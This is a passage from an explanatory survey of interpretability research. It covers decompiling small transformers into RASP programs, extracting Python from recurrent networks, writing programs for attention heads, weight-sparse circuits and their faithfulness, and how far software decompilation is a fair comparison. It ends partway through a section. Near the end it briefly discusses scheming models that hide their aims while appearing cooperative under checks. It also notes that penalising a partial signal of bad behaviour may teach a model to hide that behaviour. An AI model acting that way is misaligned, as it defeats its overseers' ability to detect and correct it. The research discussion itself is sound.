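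In a task between these two, numbers may repeat but no pair of neighbours may occur twice. At step 3,300 of training, one network solved this with two selectors, one matching the current token and the other matching the token before it. Adding them made the position that satisfied both stand out. As training continued, performance stayed about the same, but the extracted program became more complicated. An MLP now combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, with an entry for every possible triple.

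### Matching brackets

Another program handles strings of nested brackets that are never more than four deep. Writing "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, the network has to mark every symbol that could come next. With more descriptive variable names and the last two lines merged, the program is:

```
1. shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
3. prediction = sigmoid(project(inp=allowed, op=(inp==out)))
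```

With no selector, line 1 gives every position the same weight, so `shares` contains each symbol's share of the input so far. After the start marker and "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The marker occurs once, so dividing by its share converts shares into counts. The depth is therefore (1/2 − 1/4) ÷ 1/4 = 1. Line 2 then allows another "a" if the depth is below four, a "b" if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

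The code doesn't contain this rule, because no named function matched the MLP in line 2. Huang and colleagues worked out the rule from the MLP's outputs for sample inputs. The original RASP also had the problem of an unexplained function *f*, but here *f* has only a few meaningful inputs, so a person can tabulate it.

The program also ignores the order of the symbols. It would treat "ba" as balanced, even though the closing bracket comes first. This did not matter in the experiment because the network received only valid strings.

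A program for counting is more relevant to plans. Given 12 and 16, the network must write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. One matrix maps each number to the next. Meanwhile, attention heads pick out a larger number in the context, which is 16 until the count reaches it. When there is no larger number, the program produces the end marker. While writing 13, the network therefore represents a number it will write later, and this representation affects whether it continues. That arguably meets the working definition of a plan, but only in a very weak sense, because 16 is part of the input and the network doesn't choose it or compare different ways of reaching it.

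### Which networks could be decompiled

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had proposed that transformers trained on short inputs can handle longer ones when a short RASP program solves the task. This is plausible because nothing in the copying program depends on the length of the list, so the same lines work for 10 numbers or 100. A network that had learned a separate method for each length would have none for lengths it had never seen. But the evidence came from theory and from how well networks performed, and it didn't establish whether the successful networks contained short programs.

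Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The networks had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and between 16 and 256 dimensions. During training, the researchers shifted the position numbers at random so that long inputs would not use position codes the networks hadn't been trained on. They ran the decompiler on inputs of all lengths up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs, along with some others for comparison.

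The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as copying, sorting and adding binary numbers, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, like the nested brackets above.

| | Tasks that generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Tasks that did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

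All the algorithmic tasks fit the idea, and so do most of the formal languages. The three algorithmic tasks on which the networks didn't generalise were binary addition, parity and copying with repeated symbols. However, some of the successes were very easy. For one of the nine formal languages the program is a constant, and for two others it looks up which symbols can come next from the current symbol, so these three programs don't use attention.

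The programs often shrank enormously. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines both shrank to three lines, which compute the share of each letter, use the shares as scores, and apply a softmax. In "obro", "o" has twice the share of "b" or "r", so it gets the highest score. Almost all of the larger program was irrelevant to what the network did, which suggests that the length of the exact translation is a poor guide to how complicated a network's algorithm is. This is a single simple task, though, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program.

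### How a program differs from a circuit

The copying task shows why circuits are usually tied to one kind of input. The number to copy next could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn over positions would have to connect the output to every position. The program covers every case with one instruction to find the position whose previous token matches the current one. The program also gives an operation for each part, while a circuit can show that a head matters without explaining what it does.

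Programs can also show that different circuits do the same thing. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent letter, changing only the random seed. After pruning, the networks had seven different graphs of connections, but all ten gave the same program, since it didn't matter to the program which head had computed the shares. But on the task of copying with no repeated pairs, the seven networks that the method decompiled gave four different programs, so training doesn't always lead to the same algorithm.

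The extracted programs were tested only on inputs of up to 150 tokens. LaCoCo Lab's project page for this work, *Decompiling Transformers*, describes the algorithms as universal and not tied to input lengths, which goes further than these tests show. Programs that use `pos` also have a maximum input length, because `pos` has only as many entries as the network has position codes.

### Extracting Python from recurrent networks

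Transformers aren't the only ordinarily trained networks that researchers have turned into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, which extracts Python programs from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at each step:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

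Here *x* is the input, *h* the hidden state and *y* the output. The loop over the inputs is part of the network's design, so MIPS can write an ordinary Python loop and only needs to find formulas for *f* and *g*. D-RASP has no such loop and has to describe the computation through attention.

MIPS searches for a very small network that solves the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and records the hidden states as the network runs. On tasks with whole numbers or bits, these states often form tight clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, they formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit.

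Clusters can also form a regular grid that represents whole numbers. In a one-dimensional example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Relabelling the states turns *f* and *g* into lookup tables, and MIPS then searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 benchmark tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given the same tasks as numerical examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Because MIPS didn't learn from human-written code, the algorithms for those 13 tasks came from training the small networks.

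One step of MIPS would scale badly because it tries every possible way of assigning clusters to combinations of bits. Two bits give four clusters and 24 assignments, three bits give 40,320 assignments, and four give about 21 trillion. MIPS also starts from the smallest successful network it can find, whereas D-RASP could recover a three-line program from a network with far more layers and heads than the task required.

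### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to decompile networks that fail on longer inputs, because such networks probably don't contain short RASP programs. They call the failures an "interesting scientific insight" into transformers rather than a weakness of the method. They admit that the method can miss a short program, for instance if layer normalisation can't be made linear or if an MLP can't be split into functions of single variables, but they consider this uncommon.

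Their own results suggest it isn't very rare. The method couldn't decompile networks for five of the 22 tasks on which a network generalised, and all five were formal languages. The clearest case is bracket matching to a depth of three. The network was correct on every test at every length, and it was the same size as the network for depth two, which the method decompiled. A short program for depth three certainly exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the rule for depth four produces one. The decompiler failed because the network's answers changed too much when layer normalisation was made linear. The network may have used the division in layer normalisation in its calculation. Its algorithm could then be short but contain a step that D-RASP had removed in advance.

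Another of the five languages forbids three 0s in a row. A program for it would only need to check the previous two symbols, and the copying program already fetches an earlier symbol. The researchers' interpretation works better for a third language, which requires the network to remember the most recent symbol of a certain kind. Theory predicts that C-RASP, a related dialect linked to length generalisation, can't express this language. The researchers suspect that their tests were too easy to expose the network's mistakes on it.

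Even for networks that didn't generalise, the decompiler had to match the network's answers on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long inputs on which those answers were wrong and possibly erratic. A network could have a tidy program for short inputs and still fail this test. The researchers checked six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. When the decompiler had to match only inputs of up to 50 tokens, it worked for three of the six. The other three still couldn't be decompiled, with a match accuracy close to zero once layer normalisation was linear. So a network may have a short program for the lengths on which it works even if no program matches it at every length.

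The random seed also mattered. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which networks could generalise. On the task of copying with no repeated pairs, all ten generalised but the method decompiled only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised, yet the method decompiled two. The link between generalising and being decompiled is strong but not exact.

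A successful extraction is better evidence than a failed one because it produces a specific program that researchers can test against the network, including by methods stricter than match accuracy. A failure shows only that this method found no D-RASP program that was accurate enough on the chosen inputs. If the method failed on a network suspected of planning, that would not be good evidence that the network had no plan.

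## Do readable programs survive at the size of real language models?

D-RASP begins by translating the whole network, and the translation grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so by the same count as before its translation would contain about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> variables. The method removes most of them before writing them out, but Huang and colleagues used it only on networks of up to four layers. The method also works only with a kind of position code that most current language models don't use.

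In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a separate Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four real language models. BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions, has 144 heads, as does GPT-2 Small. TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3.2-3B has 672.

### Programs for attention heads

A head's attention pattern on a sentence of *n* tokens is an *n*-by-*n* matrix of fractions, with one row for each position. The researchers recorded every head's patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They kept the largest 2.5% of the fractions and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, as a list of token pairs, each with a number.

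Claude then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the whole matrix. The function receives only the text, not the model's internal vectors. It can call a grammatical parser, so it could, for instance, make every verb attend to its subject. The parser is itself a trained model, so a short program can hide much learned detail. After a first round of scoring, Claude received the program's best and worst results and revised it once. The full set of programs cost about $150.

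The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the real pattern $A$ and the program's pattern $P$. At each place in the matrix, one of the two patterns has the smaller value and the other the larger. The score divides the total of the smaller values by the total of the larger ones:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{total of } \min(A_{qk}, P_{qk})}{\text{total of } \max(A_{qk}, P_{qk})},$$

where *q* is the row and *k* the column.

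Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the second, while the program puts all of it on the first. The smaller values at each token add up to 0.8 and the larger values add up to 1.2, so the score is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Because every row of attention adds up to 1, a program that puts a share *d* of the attention in the wrong place scores (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*). A program that scores 0.70 therefore misplaces about 18% of the attention.

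For each head, the researchers also tried every program Claude had written for the same model and kept the one with the highest score. The best program was one written for a different head for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama.

| Model | Program written for the head (appendix) | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
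| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |

Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also means that Claude usually explained a head poorly when working from that head's own data. Choosing the best match from hundreds of programs is closer to sorting heads into types than to explaining each one.

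The averages in the main text are higher than those in the appendix, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This matters for one of its more hopeful claims, that heads in larger models are easier to describe. The main-text averages rise with model size, but the appendix describes the fits as generally moderate for Llama-3.2-3B and better for GPT-2. In every model, a substantial share of heads scored below 0.60, which means even the best program misplaced more than a quarter of their attention. BERT had the lowest scores.

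### What happens when programs replace heads

A high score shows only that a program's pattern resembles the head's. To test whether the resemblance was close enough for the model to use, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' patterns with the programs' patterns in the running models, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10.

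Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B. The text came from TinyStories, as did Claude's examples. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by over 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5 to 10% of the heads.

Comparing the programs with deleting the heads is more informative. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, deleting heads did more damage at every level than replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of heads. Hayes and colleagues think that many of the heads they replaced first were attention sinks. A head's attention fractions must add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to fetch, and many heads then put nearly all their attention on the first token and contribute almost nothing. "Attend to the first token" describes such a head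 accurately and earns a high score. In GPT-2, programs of this type were the best match for a substantial share of all heads.

The researchers also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. They report that programs could replace 30 to 40% of heads without significant loss, and conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. The deletion test undermines this conclusion for two of the models. Deleting heads did about as well as replacing them until half were gone in GPT-2, and until a third were gone in TinyLlama. Up to those points, the benchmarks can't distinguish a correct program from no program. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points at an accuracy near 50%, so a modest loss could easily go unnoticed. The evidence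 is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B, where programs did better than deletion.

Even a perfect set of these programs would leave most of the model unexplained. A head's output is $A\,x\,W_{OV}$, and the program supplies only the attention pattern $A$, which determines the positions the head takes information from. The original weights still determine what information the head takes and how it uses that information. In GPT-2 Small, the weights that produce the attention patterns make up about a sixth of the weights in the layers, so replacing a quarter of the heads replaces only about 4% of the layers' weights. If a model prepared a future word in its MLPs, the programs could at best show which positions later received the result.

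The MLPs have been harder to describe. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews an earlier project in which GPT-4 wrote an English description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A second model used each description to predict when the neuron would be active. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

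Model size also limits these results. The largest open models now have about a trillion parameters, over 300 times as many as Llama-3.2-3B.

### Training networks with very few connections

One explanation for these difficulties is that ordinary networks are dense. Nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to almost all its neighbors, and superposition lets the network spread one concept over many neurons. Even a simple computation may then involve thousands of small weights. If this is the main problem, a network with far fewer connections should be easier to read.

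Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea by training such networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with all other parts frozen at their average values. These sets of parts, called circuits, were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

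In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two neurons and one attention head, with nine connections in all. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In the style of RASP, and with tidier numbers than the real ones, the circuit is:

```
is_quote   = 1 at an opening quotation mark, 0 elsewhere
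quote_type = +1 at a double mark, -1 at a single mark
s          = select(k=is_quote)
closing    = aggregate(s=s, v=quote_type)
```

The attention head finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type. If the result is positive, the model writes a double quotation mark. Although nobody designed the network to fit a programming language, this circuit is easy to write as code.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This suggests two ways to fool the model. In a long list, brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls and the model should close too few. Unmatched brackets in a comment should raise the average and make the model close too many. Both attacks worked on the complete model, and the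 long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. The D-RASP program for brackets avoids the problem with long lists by converting its averages back into counts.

Predicting a failure and then finding it is much better evidence for a circuit than the circuit's small size. But the work was slow. Each of the three circuits the researchers examined closely took about a day of one person's time, and they had chosen these three because they looked simple. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals would involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

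The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was a problem in 2025, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field, still lists it as one.

#### Are the small circuits real?

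Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Apparently, a pruning procedure that can delete any part of a large network can leave a small circuit that does something the full network never did.

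In a second test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name. The model can get these right either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a sufficiently accurate circuit, and many of those circuits used only the second rule. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of such sentences, so these circuits had missed the rule the model was using.

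Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. In most of his experiments he also set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values. He suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but for the pronoun task it would also have given circuits of about 100 nodes.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning the model for a task. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python test that is true in those places. A test might check whether the current token is a number between 200 and 210. They then restored the weight only where the test was true. If the test is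 good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the test is false recovers little.

On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed the Python test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, so a reader would still have to find out what it contributes.

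#### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Retraining may not be necessary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$, where most entries of $A$ and $B$ are zero. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. At the same accuracy, the resulting circuits typically had fewer connections than those from rival methods.

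They applied this to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but then had to retrain the nonzero values because the small errors in each matrix accumulated. The method makes sparse connections far easier to obtain, but it doesn't name the units, so a person or another model would still have to turn the result into a readable program.

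In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, but only eight can be active at any position. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat". They read this circuit as a program that predicts a verb for eating when a hungry character goes looking for something to do.

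The goal represented in this program is Jack's. The network represents his hunger because that helps it predict the next word, and nothing in the circuit indicates that the network itself is trying to achieve anything. Another neuron in the model responds to words such as "plan" and "brainstorm", but that doesn't make it a plan. In a larger model, people could easily mistake representations of goals for the model's own goals, because its text is full of people with goals. The program also explains only one prediction, so it is much narrower than the procedures that Huang and colleagues extracted for inputs of any length they tested.

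The researchers also used the model to watch superposition arise. When they trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This fits the idea that dense networks hide simpler parts. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate overlapping features. Superposition may therefore be less of an obstacle to finding small circuits than researchers had assumed, even if single neurons remain hard to label.

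### Many rules and no algorithm

If a network never learned a short program, a better choice of units would not produce one. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that each favour some answers. They classify one neuron, which most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", under two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for a pattern in the digits of the result.

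Several such rules can combine to give the correct answer to a sum like 47 + 28. When one number is in the high forties and the other in the high twenties, the sum is probably in the seventies, so one rule might add a point to every answer from 70 to 79. Another might add a point to every answer ending in 5 when the last digits are 7 and 8. Only 75 gets both points. Neither rule adds the two numbers, and the network has no step for carrying a digit, but with enough rules it could still be right most of the time.

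A person could write this as a program, and each line might be readable. But the program would be a long list of weighted rules, without the natural subroutines that Daniel Filan's proposal depends on. Even if the program were accurate, pruning might not shorten it, because each rule would matter for some inputs. If hundreds of rules each pushed the model slightly towards some outcome, a reader looking for the network's goal might not find that outcome in any of them.

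Finding better units should therefore reveal short programs if superposition is the main problem, or a long list of clear rules if networks rely on heuristics. Small networks provide examples of both. MIPS recovered a proper algorithm for binary addition from a recurrent network. The transformers that Huang and colleagues trained on the same task failed on inputs longer than those in training, and no short program matched them, as one would expect if they had learned rules that covered only the training lengths.

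The sparse circuits don't show whether readable programs survive in large models, because the researchers chose simple tasks and sparse training may favour short algorithms. The attack with long lists suggests that dense models count brackets in a similar way, but closing a list is much simpler than the work people use language models for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

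### Is a complete description attainable?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to fully explain a large model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and that the field rests on a flawed assumption. Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He points out that in 2022 the best circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen whole attention heads and left out the MLPs. Researchers can now explain similar behaviours in sparse models with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model and his group trained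 new ones to be readable.

Gao's main argument is about cases in which two explanations predict the same behaviour. A scheming model, one that hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, may act just like an honest one while anyone is checking. He compares testing such a model from outside to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger. He also thinks that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to remain useful when models change. He acknowledges that all present methods score zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding might be impossible.

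A commenter on Gao's post argued that no person can hold in mind all the detail a capable model absorbs about the world. Gao could reply that a person only needs to look up the part relevant to each question. But the commenter holds that answering even one question requires understanding the whole model, because some structure elsewhere might invalidate the answer. Such structures are hard to rule out in practice, partly because some parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables others.

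This objection matters more for some questions about goals than for others. A program for one part of a network could show that the part steers the model towards a certain outcome, even if the rest of the network remains unread. To show that the model has no other goal, someone would have to account for everything the program leaves out. A safety team would usually want to know whether the model has other goals, and short programs for selected parts might not answer that question.

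Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from the ambitious aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with measurable test tasks to check progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic's researchers studied whether a Claude model could tell that it was in a test, a simple technique worked better than more complex methods. The technique adds a chosen vector to the model's activations and does not require extracting a program from the model.

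Another commenter on Gao's post saw a danger in the pragmatic approach. If developers use a partial signal of bad behaviour to correct a model, they also reward the model for avoiding the signal, and it may learn to hide the behaviour. A thorough understanding of the cause might be harder to evade and would let developers fix the problem at its source. Those are good reasons to want one, but it would still be hard to get.

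Huang and colleagues take a position between these two, expecting short programs for parts of a language model but not for the whole. Gao and colleagues suggest a way to choose the part. They have trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a sparse model's neuron-level signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They propose training a sparse model in this way on a narrow range of important behaviour in a frontier model, such as deception or goal-seeking. So far, they have tried the bridges on a four-layer model, with two tasks: choosing the type of quotation mark and deciding whether a line of Python should end in a colon.

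## How far does the comparison with decompiling software hold?

Engineers already work out what very large programs do without seeing the source code, and some researchers take this as a reason for hope about large networks. In the essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) observes that a compiled operating system is also huge and that people can often understand one eventually. How much hope this justifies depends on whether networks share the features that make software readable.

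### From source code to machine code and back

A decompiler translates a finished program into something like source code. Two well-known ones are Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, and Hex-Rays, which comes with the analysis tool IDA Pro. Both work in stages, and a short function makes it easier to see what each stage recovers. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, use this one, written in C:

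```
int *func0(int n) {
    int *out = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    *out = n;
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        *(out + i) = *(out + i - 1) + 2;
    return out;
}
```

The function reserves memory for *n* whole numbers, stores *n* in the first place, and makes each later number 2 larger than the one before it. For *n* = 3, the result is 3, 5, 7. An optimising compiler could turn the function into the following instructions for an x86-64 processor, the kind in most PCs. The notes after the semicolons are for the reader and don't exist in the program:

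```
       push   rbx
       mov    ebx, edi          ; keep n
       movsxd rdi, edi
       shl    rdi, 2            ; 4 * n
       call   malloc
       mov    [rax], ebx        ; first number = n
       cmp    ebx, 1
       jle    done
       lea    edx, [rbx+2]      ; next number
       lea    ecx, [rbx+rbx*2]  ; 3 * n
       lea    rsi, [rax+4]      ; next place
again: mov    [rsi], edx
       add    edx, 2
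       add    rsi, 4
       cmp    edx, ecx
       jne    again
done:  pop    rbx
       ret
```

The file contains only bytes. Disassembly turns them back into instructions. For example, 83 C2 02 becomes `add edx, 2`. The processor's manual defines the meaning of every instruction, so this stage involves little guesswork once the tool knows which bytes are instructions and which are data.

Next, the decompiler lifts the instructions into an intermediate representation that spells out their effects. The last `cmp` sets hidden flags, which `jne` then checks. In the intermediate representation, the pair can become one statement that goes back to `again` if `edx` differs from `ecx`. The decompiler also traces each value from where the program computes it to where the program uses it. Register `rdi` holds *n*, then 4*n* after the shift, and passes this value to `malloc`, the standard function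 that reserves memory. The decompiler merges these steps into `malloc(4 * n)`.

The decompiler works out the control flow from the jumps. The jump to `done` skips some instructions when *n* is at most 1, so it becomes an `if`. The jump to `again` goes backwards, so it becomes a loop with the test at the end. Compilers sometimes rearrange code so much that the jumps fit no familiar pattern, and the decompiler then has to use `goto` statements, which are hard to follow.

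Compiled code shows types only indirectly. The loop writes four bytes at a time and moves forward by four, so each item is four bytes wide. `jle` compares signed numbers, so *n* is probably a signed integer. Since `malloc` returns a memory address, `rax` must contain one after the call.

Finally, the decompiler prints C-like code. This is IDA Pro's version, slightly tidied, with the kind of placeholder that would replace the function's name in a stripped file, one without its names:

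```
_DWORD *sub_1139(int a1) {
    _DWORD *result = malloc(4LL * a1);
    *result = a1;
    if (a1 > 1) {
        int v2 = a1 + 2;
        _DWORD *v3 = result + 1;
        do {
            *v3 = v2;
            v2 += 2;
            ++v3;
        } while (v2 != 3 * a1);
    }
    return result;
}
```

The recovered code behaves the same as the original. For an input of 3, it stores 3, 5 and 7, and stops when `v2` reaches 9. The names `n`, `out` and `i` are permanently lost, as any comments would be, and so is much of the structure. The programmer's loop counted places in the list and added 2 to the previous number. The recovered loop has no such counter, never reads the previous number, and stops at 3*n*, which does not appear in the source.

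No decompiler could recover the original source with certainty, because different source code, such as `out[i] = n + 2*i`, could have compiled to the same machine code. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore describes the practical goal as readable code that does the same thing, not the original source.

The purpose is lost too. The function appears to solve an exercise from HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, about how many stones go in each level of a pile, but nothing in either version of the code refers to stones.

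### Decompilers that learn

Writing a decompiler's rules by hand is slow. The security company Avast needed 24 developers and seven years for its decompiler RetDec, according to *Towards Neural Decompilation* (Katz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019). Katz and colleagues trained a neural network instead. Their system generates random snippets of C, compiles them, and learns to translate the compiled code back into C. To check a translation, it compiles the C again and compares the output with the original low-level code. Two of the researchers, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, later helped design RASP.

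In tests of 2,000 random snippets each, the system decompiled over 97% from LLVM's intermediate representation and 88% from x86 assembly. The x86 rate rose from 74% after one round of training to 88% after six, with each round adding examples based on the system's own mistakes. The snippets used only a small part of C, and the system failed more often on longer ones.

*A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented Coda, which drafts a program and then repairs it. After each repair, Coda compiles the draft and keeps the change only if the result is no further from the original machine code than before. It recovered 82% of programs on average. Commercial decompilers scored 0%, but Fu and colleagues note that those tools are designed only to preserve what a program does, not its source-level form. Coda relied on having the right compiler, as did the decompilers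 for Tracr networks.

Most recent decompilers use large language models. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the job between two models. The first recovers the structure and uses placeholders for names, so an opaque memory access might become `var3->field2->field3`. The second guesses the names and might turn this into `entry->key->obj.markers`. The usual score is the re-executability rate, which *CoDe-R* (2026) defines as the share of recovered functions that compile and pass their unit tests. *SK2Decompile* reports rates of about 70% on HumanEval and 60% on MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises.

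AutoDecompiler also learns from failed tests. Liu, Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function above. A language model's first attempt set each later number to `(i + 1) * 2 + n`, which compiles and looks sensible but gives 3, 7, 9 for an input of 3. With the failed test in its prompt, the model corrected the formula to `i * 2 + n`. These are some of the re-executability rates they report, averaged over four levels of compiler optimisation:

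| System | Input | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Machine code | 14% | 9% |
| IDA Pro | Machine code | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 | Assembly | 60% | 56% |
| AutoDecompiler (30B) | Assembly | 88% | 70% |
| SK2Decompile | IDA Pro's output | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | IDA Pro's output | 72% | 61% |
| AutoDecompiler (30B) | IDA Pro's output | 99% | 68% |

AutoDecompiler had up to three attempts and received the results of failed tests, so the comparison favours it. The scores also depend heavily on who does the testing. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, found that Ghidra's output passed the tests for 81% of HumanEval functions, rather than 14%. AutoDecompiler scored 1%, because its code usually failed to compile. One possible reason for the difference between Ghidra's two scores is how its placeholder types were handled, since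 an ordinary C compiler rejects them unless someone defines them. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 metrics in recent work, so it's hard to give one figure for the state of the art.

Passing the supplied tests also doesn't guarantee that a recovered function behaves like the original. Liu, Raff and Micinski generated new inputs automatically and ran the original and recovered functions on them. Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input. One benchmark function divides a grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. None of its ten tests reaches that last band, so SK2Decompile's version passed all ten despite handling the band incorrectly.

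A language model that rewrote Ghidra's output for 291 functions from real projects raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original's behaviour fell from 74% to 62%. Where Ghidra can't recover something, it leaves a visible placeholder. Language models often replace the placeholder with a made-up field, type or function. Across the systems tested, 53% of compiled functions with such replacements behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without.

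Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt (2022) warned in *Beyond the C* that a traditional decompiler can refuse code it can't handle, while a neural one always produces output. Likewise, Thurnherr's decompiler, a neural network that translates weights into RASP, would write a program even for weights unlike any in its training data, and the program might look reasonable.

### Matching the parts

Olah pairs the parts of a program with the parts of a network. The first four rows below are his pairs, and the last three extend the comparison:

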